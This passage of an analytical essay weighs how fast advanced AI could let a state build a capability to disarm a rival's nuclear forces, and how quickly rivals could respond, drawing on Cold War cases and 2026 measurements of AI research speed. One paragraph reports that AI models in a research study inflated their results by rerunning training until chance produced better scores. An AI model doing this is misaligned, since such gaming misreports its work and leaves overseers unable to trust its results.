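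The star tracker is expensive because few people buy it, whereas a missile shield would be a very large order. Pimpale's longer report describes a shield with about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The United States now has 44, all on the ground, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If a new interceptor cost $10 billion to develop and $1 million to build, an order of 100 would cost $101 million per interceptor, and free development would cut that to $1 million. An order of 100,000 would cost $1.1 million per interceptor, and free development would save only 9 percent. Cheaper engineering therefore helps most with equipment that a military buys in small numbers, such as specialized satellites. AI might also find designs that are cheaper to build, which would help with large orders too, but the two companies' accounts provide no evidence of that.

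He also cites a 2021 study by Edward Felten and colleagues that ranked industries by their exposure to AI. Aerospace manufacturing was at the 70th percentile, about the same as real estate. The score measures how much an industry's jobs draw on abilities in which AI is improving, so it is some evidence that AI will change the work but little evidence about prices.

Pimpale is more convincing about the extra costs of defense work. Contractors have to document everything, and they can hire only people with security clearances, which shrinks the pool of workers and raises wages. An AI needs to be cleared only once, after which the government can run as many copies as it likes. But if every project used the same model, a flaw in that model could end up in all of them.

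Even a tenfold saving may not change the economics of missile defense in the way he describes. In his example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, which makes a shield uneconomical. Building more interceptors would make sense if they cost $100,000 each, but that would take a hundredfold cut. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile. A shield in orbit also needs many interceptors for every missile. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay that expects governments to automate military research, puts the number at more than 1,600 for a single North Korean Hwasong-18.

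An attacker might still be willing to pay for enough interceptors. If ten missiles survived its first strike and launched together from one area, it might need 16,000 interceptors, which at $1 million each would cost $16 billion. That is less than 2 percent of what Congress gave the American military for 2026. At $10 million each, they would cost $160 billion.

### Amdahl's law

Cheaper hardware does not necessarily arrive sooner. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a job shortens the whole job only so much, because the other parts still take as long as before. The computer designer Gene Amdahl put the law forward in 1967 to explain why adding processors speeds up a computer less than one might hope.

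Take a ten-year program with six years of thinking work, such as design, analysis and paperwork, and four years of physical work, such as building and testing prototypes. If AI makes the thinking *s* times faster, the program takes

6/*s* + 4 years.

If the thinking were ten times faster, the program would take 4.6 years. If the thinking took no time, it would still take four years, so even perfect engineers could make the program only 2.5 times as fast. The table shows the effect of shortening the physical work too.

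| Physical work | Thinking twice as fast | Thinking ten times as fast | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 7 years | 4.6 years | 4 years |
| 2 years | 5 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 1 year | 4 years | 1.6 years | 1 year |

Once the thinking is ten times faster, making it instant saves only about seven more months, while halving the physical work saves two years. Very advanced AI would therefore shorten a program mainly by reducing the physical work.

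Pimpale himself cites Amdahl's law, writing that even infinitely capable AI would at some point stop speeding up a project because people could not run the experiments fast enough. He also calls it an open question whether AI can greatly accelerate the design and mass production of military hardware, and his estimate of two to five years assumes that it can.

The split between six and four years is invented, and real programs are less tidy. Shipyards often start building before the drawings are finished, so the two kinds of work overlap and faster drawing saves less time than the formula implies. But a good deal of physical work is redoing what engineers got wrong, and better engineering would avoid some of it.

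### Fewer trials, parallel building and robots

Suppose the four years of physical work consist of eight six-month rounds, in which a team builds a prototype, tests it and learns what to change. If AI catches enough faults in simulation to eliminate half the rounds, the physical work takes two years. Faster design work would also let the team build and test several versions at once. If that halves the number of rounds again, the physical work takes one year, and with tenfold faster thinking the whole program takes 1.6 years.

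Building in parallel works only if the team knows what to vary. If five versions of a sensor all share a fault nobody thought of, the team learns about it no sooner than it would have by building one. Proving that a missile is reliable takes the same number of trials whether people or AI designed it.

Robots could do some of the building, and would be especially useful in shipyards that cannot find enough welders, but the robots would have to be made first. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* found that robot output doubles about every three years on average, with large differences between types, and that it cannot grow much faster until new factories open. Most parts are plentiful. The main exception is the high-precision reducer, a gear unit for robot joints, whose supply limits humanoid robot production to roughly 500,000 a year, about 30 times current output. At the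 average growth rate, production would take about 15 years to reach that limit. A government in a hurry could pay for new factories sooner, but it would still have to wait for them to be built.

### An industrial explosion

Some researchers expect robots and AI to remove the limits on production. In an industrial explosion, automated factories would build more robots and more factories like themselves, so output would grow without more human workers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast this could happen. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.

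Damon Binder estimated how fast the economy could expand if machines did all the physical work and most output went into building more machines. He used the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Military planners have used such tables to study how fast industry could mobilize for war. Binder found that the economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. The calculation assumes no new science. Today's economy grows far more slowly partly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and has no workers to staff extra factories.

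The first few years would be much slower, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double after AGI arrives. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. In the meantime, investors would bid against one another for machine tools and construction workers, raising the prices of physical goods. This counts against Pimpale's expectation that AI will make hardware cheaper. AI that can do the engineering might also set off a boom that makes metal, machinery and labor more expensive, unless the government reserves them for its weapons.

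In answer to Amdahl's law, Binder also argues that if humans still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. This works for an economy with millions of workers to reassign, but less well for building a single submarine, because an accountant cannot quickly become a nuclear welder and only so many welders can fit inside the hull.

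Raw materials are another common objection. Mining makes up only about 1 percent of output, so Binder thinks even large increases in its cost would matter little. According to the summary of *How fast is post-AGI growth*, a long interview with him by the research group Forethought, his result holds even under heavy regulation. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) were more cautious in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They weighed nine arguments against the idea that AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They judged such growth plausible but thought high confidence in it was not yet justified.

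If a rival needs four years to protect its nuclear forces, a few years of slow diffusion can decide whether a window of vulnerability opens at all. Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, which is a reasonable view for someone forecasting the century.

An attacker also doesn't need the whole economy to double. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that Golden Dome's orbital interceptors would cost about $42 billion a year, which the United States can already afford. It lacks specialized factories and skilled workers, but a modest number of robots in the right places might help with both. Explosive economic growth would matter more in a long arms race. Binder points out that once output doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

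### What AI has sped up so far

The best measurements come from AI companies, where AI helps build its successors. In the fall of 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. In one year the company had made as much progress on benchmarks as in the two years before October 2025.

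METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate of the acceleration itself ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

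A doubling is large, but much smaller than one might expect given how much of the work AI already does. Binder writes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Amdahl's law may explain the difference. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, argues that if the work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a fixed limit. If coding used to take half of everyone's time, that limit is a doubling. The limit would rise if AI also took over the other half, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

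AI does worse when it has to carry out a whole research project. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new method for the later stages of AI training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, mostly by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Two newer models, which probably knew the human method from their training data, still failed to match it. Owen and Bye concluded that having ideas and carrying them out both remain bottlenecks.

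Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Human researchers had to check every result, which took fairly little effort because the experiments were software. If an AI made similar claims about a rocket engine, engineers might have to build and fire the engine to check them, so an unreliable AI engineer could add to the physical work it was supposed to reduce.

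AI models also still struggle with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees. These results are from one year, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. Pimpale is writing about the mid-2030s, so failures in 2026 do not refute him.

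### From code to hardware

There seems to be no comparable public measurement of how much AI speeds up the design of satellites, missiles or submarines. As of February 2026, Pruet and colleagues found "very few measurements" of AI's impact even on science in general. The case for tenfold faster defense engineering therefore rests mostly on extrapolation from software.

Pimpale defends the extrapolation by pointing out that models tend to improve in many fields together. But he expects some kinds of engineering to change before others. Software development is the most established use, and AI companies are already working on circuit design. He calls automated hardware design more speculative, because current models are poor at interpreting images and make frequent mistakes about physical objects. He blames these weaknesses on a lack of training data, since people rarely write down everyday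 physical reasoning, and expects companies to commission the data once it becomes valuable.

AI may well be able to do defense engineering where a computer can check the answer. Pruet and colleagues conclude from recent AI history that deep learning can solve any problem where success is measurable, given enough data and computing power. Software is the ideal case because a computer can test a program within seconds. Engineers can also simulate circuits, orbits and the stresses in a metal frame quite accurately, so AI could try thousands of designs before anyone built one. A submarine's faint wake under real waves is much harder to simulate, so AI would have to wait for measurements at sea, which would take about as long as they do for people. Gains in software are therefore likely to carry over fairly well to satellites and their electronics, and least well to finding submarines.

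#### Tenfold faster research on undersea sensing

Pruet and colleagues' scenario, in which AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, is more ambitious than this. They present it as an illustration, not a forecast. By Amdahl's law, a whole field can speed up tenfold only if no more than a tenth of its work continues at the old pace. Sea trials, ship time and the manufacture of experimental sensors probably take up more than that. Microsoft's chief executive has set a similar goal for chemistry and materials science, of making 250 years of progress in 25. Pruet and colleagues also quote Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI could even slow science down by making good predictions from wrong theories, which would keep those theories in use.

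AI could plausibly bring about this scenario by helping researchers find better materials for detecting submarines. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, can make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors, and large numbers of these might pick up submarines' steel hulls. But superconductors work only when very cold, so the detectors are hard to use at sea. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Pruet and colleagues report promising signs but no confirmed breakthrough.

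Even a spectacular improvement in submarine detectors would leave an attacker with a lot to build. The magnetic disturbance from a submarine weakens with the cube of the distance, so a detector 1,000 times more sensitive works only ten times as far away. Suppose today's detectors reach one kilometer and the new ones reach ten. Each new detector then covers about 310 square kilometers, and watching 78 million square kilometers (30 million square miles) of ocean at once would take about 250,000 of them. The attacker would need far fewer if it could follow each submarine from its port. After a century's worth of progress in theory, it would still have to manufacture the detectors, put them on drones or buoys, and keep them working in salt water.

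### Paperwork and permission

AI might also reduce delays that have nothing to do with engineering. Pimpale supports one version of this claim, in which AI writes the many cost estimates, test plans and compliance documents that a defense program requires. Language models are good at writing documents, so this seems likely to happen early. But approval also involves waiting for officials to decide. If a team takes 60 days to write a proposal and officials take 120 days to review it, using AI to write the proposal in a day only shortens the total from 180 days to 121. Officials could use AI to read faster, but they may also have many more proposals to read if writing one takes little effort.

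The AI Futures Project makes a bolder claim, that superintelligence could persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. The group also suggests a feedback loop in which government staff who rely on AI for advice write rules that favor more AI. In a survey it cited in 2025, 51 percent of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. An AI could plausibly find the regulation that blocks a project and draft a lawful waiver. Persuading people to give up authority is harder, because many of them benefit from the rules. For example, a member of Congress may protect a shipyard in the home district despite understanding the argument for closing it.

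Officials would also have their own AI advisers. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that very persuasive AI would work well on an ordinary person without such help, but would not manipulate foreign leaders who can ask their own AI systems to examine its arguments.

Determined leaders can remove much of the red tape without AI, as they did for the Manhattan Project. A forecast that shortens approval times because the country is in a hurry, and then shortens them again because AI does the paperwork, counts much of the same saving twice. AI would make more difference in peacetime, when leaders do not care enough about a project to override objections to it.

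### Two to five years

The crash programs offer a rough check on Pimpale's estimate. The successful ones took about three and a half to seven years to put useful numbers of a weapon or satellite into service. Suppose 40 percent of that time was thinking and 60 percent was physical work, with the larger share going to physical work because production delayed the atomic bomb more than design did. If AI made the thinking ten times faster, the total would fall to 64 percent, or about 2.2 to 4.5 years, which is almost exactly Pimpale's range. Two to five years is a reasonable guess for a single system built with wartime priority on science that already works.

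A disarming capability needs several such systems, and they would compete for the same rockets, test ranges and electronics factories. The interceptors look like the hardest part to finish in time. Putting 100,000 of them into orbit within five years would mean launching 20,000 a year, about 25 times the military's recent pace for satellites. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* expects AI to put the United States years or even centuries ahead in military technology, but it still says missile defenses would take years to build. It calls the Trump administration's three-year estimate for Golden Dome generous.

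Pimpale's estimate is also hard to combine with the peacetime surprise attack he considers most feasible, because no government could launch 20,000 interceptors a year in secret. A government willing to strike without a large shield might get satellites that track launchers, and the software to use them, toward the short end of his range.

The two to five years begin only when a country has a large enough lead, and the lead has to last. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. He thinks leads may grow once governments treat AI research as a military secret and AI does more of the research itself. If the lead stayed at seven months and the attacker needed three years to field its forces, the rival would spend the last 29 months with AI engineers at least as good as those the attacker started with.

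## Whether the delay gives a rival time to respond

If a rival learns of the danger four years into a five-year program, it has one year left to respond. Slow fielding protects the rival only if it notices early enough and its own armed forces, which may be as slow as the attacker's, act in time.

### What a rival can see

Interceptors in orbit are probably the most conspicuous part of a disarming capability, because no state can hide a large rocket launch from a rival that has early-warning satellites. Pimpale thinks that a shield that could stop a weakened retaliation would take three to five years to build, and that an attacker would struggle to disguise it. He notes that the Soviet Union greatly enlarged its stock of warheads in the 1980s in response to American work on missile defense.

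But a rival can see the hardware without recognizing the threat. A radar satellite that tracks tanks can also track mobile launchers, and the United States already has hundreds of spy satellites in orbit for ordinary military reasons. If it launched fifty more, Chinese analysts would have to work out what they were for and convince their leaders, which would use up some of the warning time.

A small network of undersea sensors can stay secret for longer. Between 1951 and 1958, the US Navy laid arrays of underwater microphones along both American coasts and near Hawaii. It kept the exact locations and performance of this Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS) secret for years. According to the Submarine Force Museum, the Soviet Union gained a source on SOSUS in the late 1960s, when a Navy communications specialist named John Walker began passing it secrets. By then the first array was more than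 fifteen years old. The War Horse reports that Walker's spy ring went undetected for nearly 18 years. A rival with a similar agent in the right office might learn of a secret program almost as soon as it began.

Foreign analysts can't photograph software that searches satellite images. Such software may also be what Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call a clandestine capability, one that, unlike a tank, may stop working once the other side learns about it. For example, East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American program of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet command and control, including that of nuclear forces. The Soviet Union may have fixed the weaknesses in its nuclear forces by the mid-1980s, in which case the advantage lasted only a few years.

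Governments sometimes reveal secret capabilities to impress a rival. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that governments are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when they doubt that the rival can counter it. A defender will therefore tend to get the least warning of the capabilities it could counter most quickly. It will tend to get early warning of satellites and interceptors, which take years to counter, but little warning of a new method for recognizing trucks, which it might defeat in weeks with different netting.

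A rival may also know about a threat and still not know how to respond. In the 1980s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft were effective but fed it false information about how they worked. The CIA reported in 1988 that it had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Similarly, a state could boast that its software finds mobile launchers without revealing which disguises still work against it.

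### How long countermeasures take

The fastest countermeasures need no new equipment. A government can move launchers out of their garrisons and submarines out of port within hours or days if it already has trained crews and working procedures. Soviet forces lacked these around 1960. Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in 1960 that the Soviets kept no bombers on alert and needed six to eight hours just to load the planes. According to *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015), Soviet forces cut their launch time during the 1960s from several hours at best to minutes in a crisis.

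Decoys and netting take somewhat longer because someone has to make them and crews have to practice with them. Pimpale agrees that a defender could build decoys and tunnels relatively quickly. In a crisis, a state could also attack the satellites and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage, although Lalwani called this a provocative step that was less likely in peacetime.

China provides the best recent figures for larger projects. In 2020 it began building fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, and outside researchers found the first in commercial satellite images in mid-2021. The Pentagon judged that China had probably finished at least 300 silos in 2022, but at the end of 2025 it thought only a little over 100 held missiles. Even an empty silo helps the defender, because an attacker who cannot tell which ones are empty has to hit them all. At two warheads each, hitting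 300 silos would take 600 warheads. By the Pentagon's estimates, China's warhead stock also grew from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024.

The first three times in the table are rough estimates. The others come from real programs.

| Countermeasure | Time needed | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out launchers and submarines | Hours to days | Estimate for forces with trained crews |
| Netting, decoys and new driving routines | Weeks to months | Estimate |
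| Tunnels and shelters | Months to years | Estimate |
| 300 new silos | About 2 years to build, more than 5 to fill | China since 2020 |
| Nearly three times as many warheads | About 4 years | China, 2020 to 2024 |
| New or quieter submarines | 10 to 20 years | Soviet submarines from the late 1960s, American Columbia class |

China started expanding its nuclear forces before anyone had an AI system that threatened them, and it already had factories for missiles and warheads. A state that had to start from nothing would need longer.

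Some of the fastest measures are dangerous. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that launchers driving faster have more accidents, and that a government worried about its communications might let lower-ranking officers decide to launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems than states that trust it. A rival that is warned late has time only for the quick measures, so it may keep its second-strike capability but run a higher risk of starting a war by accident.

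### A defender that was slow to adapt

The best-documented case of a nuclear power responding slowly to a threat is from the Cold War, when the Soviet Union took many years to fix a weakness in its missile submarines that the United States was already exploiting.

The US Navy found these submarines by listening. At a certain depth, sound travels more slowly than in the water above and below, so sound waves bend back toward that depth and can travel very far. SOSUS arrays in this layer could pick up a noisy submarine hundreds of miles away. The arrays gave only a rough position, which the Navy passed to aircraft and quiet attack submarines that searched the area. An attack submarine sometimes followed a Soviet missile submarine for its entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with the Soviet submarines they were following.

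The American advantage lasted about two decades. In *The Third Battle*, Cote dates the US Navy's "happy time" from 1960 to 1980, followed by a decade of "acoustic parity," when the best Soviet submarines became about as quiet as American ones.

The Soviet Union fixed part of the problem fairly soon. Its Yankee-class submarines, which entered service in 1968, had to sail into the Atlantic to get within missile range of the United States. In 1973 it introduced the Delta class, whose missiles could reach American targets from waters near home, where the rest of the Soviet navy could protect the submarines. Soviet engineers had begun developing the longer-range missile before Walker started spying, so the missile was not simply a response to what he revealed.

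Making submarines quieter took much longer. The Victor III attack submarine, the first Soviet submarine to surprise the Americans with its quietness, went to sea in 1978. The Akula, which roughly matched its American contemporaries, followed in the mid-1980s. If Soviet leaders understood the problem by about 1968, they needed five years for a partial solution, ten for a fairly quiet attack submarine and about sixteen for a very quiet one, while their missile submarines remained louder.

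The Soviet delay in quieting submarines had far more to do with quality control than with secret science. Builders quiet a submarine by mounting its machinery on flexible supports and insisting on high quality in every pump and pipe. When a new American submarine, the Gurnard, turned out to be noisy, the Navy traced the problem to many small imperfections in suppliers' parts rather than to the design. The Soviet navy had less power to impose such standards because its shipyards belonged to strong, independent ministries. American experts repeatedly expected it to quiet its submarines sooner than it did, and in 1976 they were still surprised by how noisy the newest Delta submarines were.

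The Americans also adapted to the Delta class. They tried to pick up these submarines as they left port, sent ships towing long, sensitive sonar arrays closer to Soviet waters, and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said he had felt able to do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines on very short notice, though he was describing his own command and his claim was never tested in war. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected critics to object to how often they wrote "likely," "suggestive" and "could have" about American intelligence.

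#### Why it never became a disarming capability

The Navy could follow many submarines, but the Soviet Union had most of its warheads on land. During the 1960s it built more missiles, put them in hardened silos and learned to launch them quickly. Pimpale cites a secret 1983 American study that found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. The Air Force eventually deployed only 50 MX missiles with ten warheads each, too few to cover even half the silos. When that deployment began in 1986, the Soviet Union had already started to deploy the SS-25, a nuclear missile on a mobile launcher.

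The Soviet Union's nuclear forces were not all vulnerable at the same time. Its submarines were easiest to follow around 1970, when American missiles were not accurate enough to threaten most of its silos. When more accurate missiles arrived in the 1980s, some Soviet missiles had become mobile, and the United States still had no defense against any that survived. A state with several kinds of nuclear forces can take longer to fix one of them if the others are safe. An attacker with advanced AI might threaten several at once, which would make the Soviet case a less reassuring precedent.

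Long and Green take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked at any particular time, but they provide evidence that the United States was slow too. In July 1985, soon after the SS-25 appeared, President Reagan ordered an urgent program to attack mobile targets. According to an official National Security Agency history, the goal was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the mobile missiles. The government paid for a very expensive stealth drone that would fly over the Soviet Union and watch the missiles continuously, but the Cold War ended before the drone was ready.

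The work on retargeting missiles took even longer. By 1988, Air Force studies had shown how crews could give ten missiles new targets in under 12 minutes. The Air Force fielded an upgrade based on these studies in the 1990s and finished a further one in 2006. The RQ-170, a stealth drone that could do part of the original job, became public only in 2009, 24 years after Reagan's order. Much of the urgency and money had disappeared with the Soviet Union, so a determined attacker would probably have been faster. Still, the hunt for mobile launchers had a presidential order and secret funding, and the launchers entered service before the main new tool for hunting them did.

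### Who would adapt faster

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the defender has the easier job, because simple measures such as netting and decoys are enough to make the attacker doubt that it would succeed. Stefanick (2025) similarly expects protection for submarines to improve faster than the threat to them, because a navy can protect its own submarines with the same technologies used to hunt them. For example, Russia and China could put sensors in the waters near home where their missile submarines patrol, to detect foreign submarines or drones following them.

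Pimpale accepts that a defender could protect itself in the short term by adding silos, launchers and submarines. But he expects a country with a large lead in AI to overcome each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent new ones. Past arms races also ended partly because both sides found them about equally expensive, whereas AI would make weapons cheaper mainly for the leader.

The more decoys the defender has, the better the attacker's AI would have to be at recognizing them. By the earlier estimate, destroying 100 moving launchers takes 11 warheads each, or 1,100 in total, if the sightings are five minutes old. If the defender adds 300 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from real launchers, the total rises to 4,400. If the attacker's software correctly ruled out 90 percent of the decoys, 30 would remain as targets and the total would fall to 1,430.

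The defender could respond by building more decoys. If the software dismissed 90 percent of them, the defender would need 3,000 to leave the attacker with 300 false targets again. If it dismissed 99 percent, the defender would need 30,000. At $100,000 each, the decoys would cost $300 million or $3 billion. A large nuclear power could afford either, though it might have trouble finding 30,000 drivers. Pimpale's argument about cost therefore holds for decoys only if the software is extremely good, or if AI makes other ways of telling decoys from real targets very cheap. The argument is stronger for silos, because a silo costs more to build than a decoy truck.

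Both the time and the money each side needs to adapt matter. If a defender changes its launchers' disguises every six months and the attacker needs five months to see through each new disguise, the launchers are exposed for one month in six. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one month, that exposure rises to five months in six.

However, the attacker can learn to see through a disguise only after observing it, so Pimpale's argument is less convincing for countermeasures the defender saves for a crisis than for those in daily use. Saving a disguise for a crisis also has a drawback, because a crew that has rarely practiced with it may use it badly.

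#### Desperate measures

A defender with weak AI might look for alternatives to competing with the leader. Pimpale considers sabotage of the leader's AI projects, but thinks it would work only before the lead became large. He also considers a treaty to limit satellites or interceptors, but the leader would have little reason to sign one.

Pimpale's most extreme option is a salted bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to produce as much long-lasting radioactive fallout as possible. A state would explode such bombs on its own territory and let the wind carry the fallout to the attacker, so missile defenses could not stop them. He thinks a nuclear power could build them at short notice, and that the threat would deter even a country far ahead in AI if the state could detonate enough of them.

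But most of the fallout would land near the explosions and kill the defender's own people, so the attacker might not believe the threat. The attacker could also try to destroy the bombs in its first strike. Salted bombs support the view that old technology can preserve some deterrence, but few governments would want to put their own people in such danger.

#### What states with their own AI could do

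*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons would buy a threatened state some time, but argues that only a state with its own advanced AI could use that time well enough to remain secure. According to the essay, the United States could probably not disarm China, which could use its own AI to automate industry and design new weapons. Each improvement would make a first strike less certain to succeed, giving China time for further improvements. Russia has many more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that it would become steadily weaker. Smaller nuclear powers, with fewer warheads and less varied forces, would be the easiest to disarm.

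The essay's case against Russia is mostly about economic decline. It describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese economies grow so fast that Russia loses all its influence except for its nuclear weapons, and eventually collapses politically as the Soviet Union did. That could happen without anyone finding a single Russian submarine, and it would take much longer than a sudden disarming strike. Pimpale also expects Russia to use openly released AI models several years behind the best ones, which might be good enough to plan decoys' routes or check its own bases for visible patterns.

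According to the essay, three years, the Trump administration's estimate for building Golden Dome, is more than enough time for a rival to add warheads or sabotage the unfinished shield. China's record partly supports this. China built hundreds of silos in about two years, but had filled only about a third of them after more than five. Three years would help a rival already producing missiles and warheads much more than one that had to build the factories first.

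On all three positions, a defender could protect itself for a while. The positions differ mainly on what happens after several rounds of measures and countermeasures. If a disarming strike becomes possible suddenly, the first rounds matter most, and simple measures have a good chance of working then if the defender knows it needs them.

### A hardware route and a software route

The two ways of gaining a disarming capability differ in whether fielding, warning or response time matters most.

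Suppose an attacker takes the hardware route and spends five years putting interceptors and new sensors into orbit. The rival understands the threat after one year and needs three more to add silos, launchers and decoys. Now suppose the attacker takes the software route and spends six months applying better AI to images it already collects. The rival learns of this only after three years, but then needs six months to change its disguises and driving routines. The table shows both cases, each with one variation. The numbers are illustrative but fall within the ranges given by the evidence so far.

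| Route | Fielding | Warning | Response | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 5 years | 1 year | 3 years | None |
| Hardware, built faster with AI | 3 years | 1 year | 3 years | 1 year |
| Software | 6 months | 3 years | 6 months | 3 years |
| Software, rival prepares at once | 6 months | None | 6 months | None |

Slow adoption does protect the rival on the hardware route, because the rival is safe in year four and the attacker isn't ready until year five. But if AI and wartime urgency cut the fielding time to three years, the rival would be vulnerable for a year. It could prevent this by responding a year faster, for instance by relying on decoys and dispersal until the silos were ready.

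Slow adoption gives almost no protection on the software route, because the attacker has little left to adopt. Even if the rival could change its disguises overnight, its window of vulnerability would shrink only from three years to two and a half. Nearly all of that window comes from the time the rival takes to learn of the threat, so better intelligence would help it more than faster production.

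A rival could also act without waiting for a warning. As soon as it learned that an adversary had much better AI, it could assume that the AI might already be able to find its launchers, and change their disguises and routes. Lalwani recommended that governments check their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit, whether or not they expect AI to advance suddenly. These precautions cost much less than a new submarine, but someone has to persuade a military to disrupt its routines over a threat that nobody has seen.

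The three-year window in the table also applies mainly to mobile launchers, so a rival that kept even one missile submarine hidden at sea could still retaliate.
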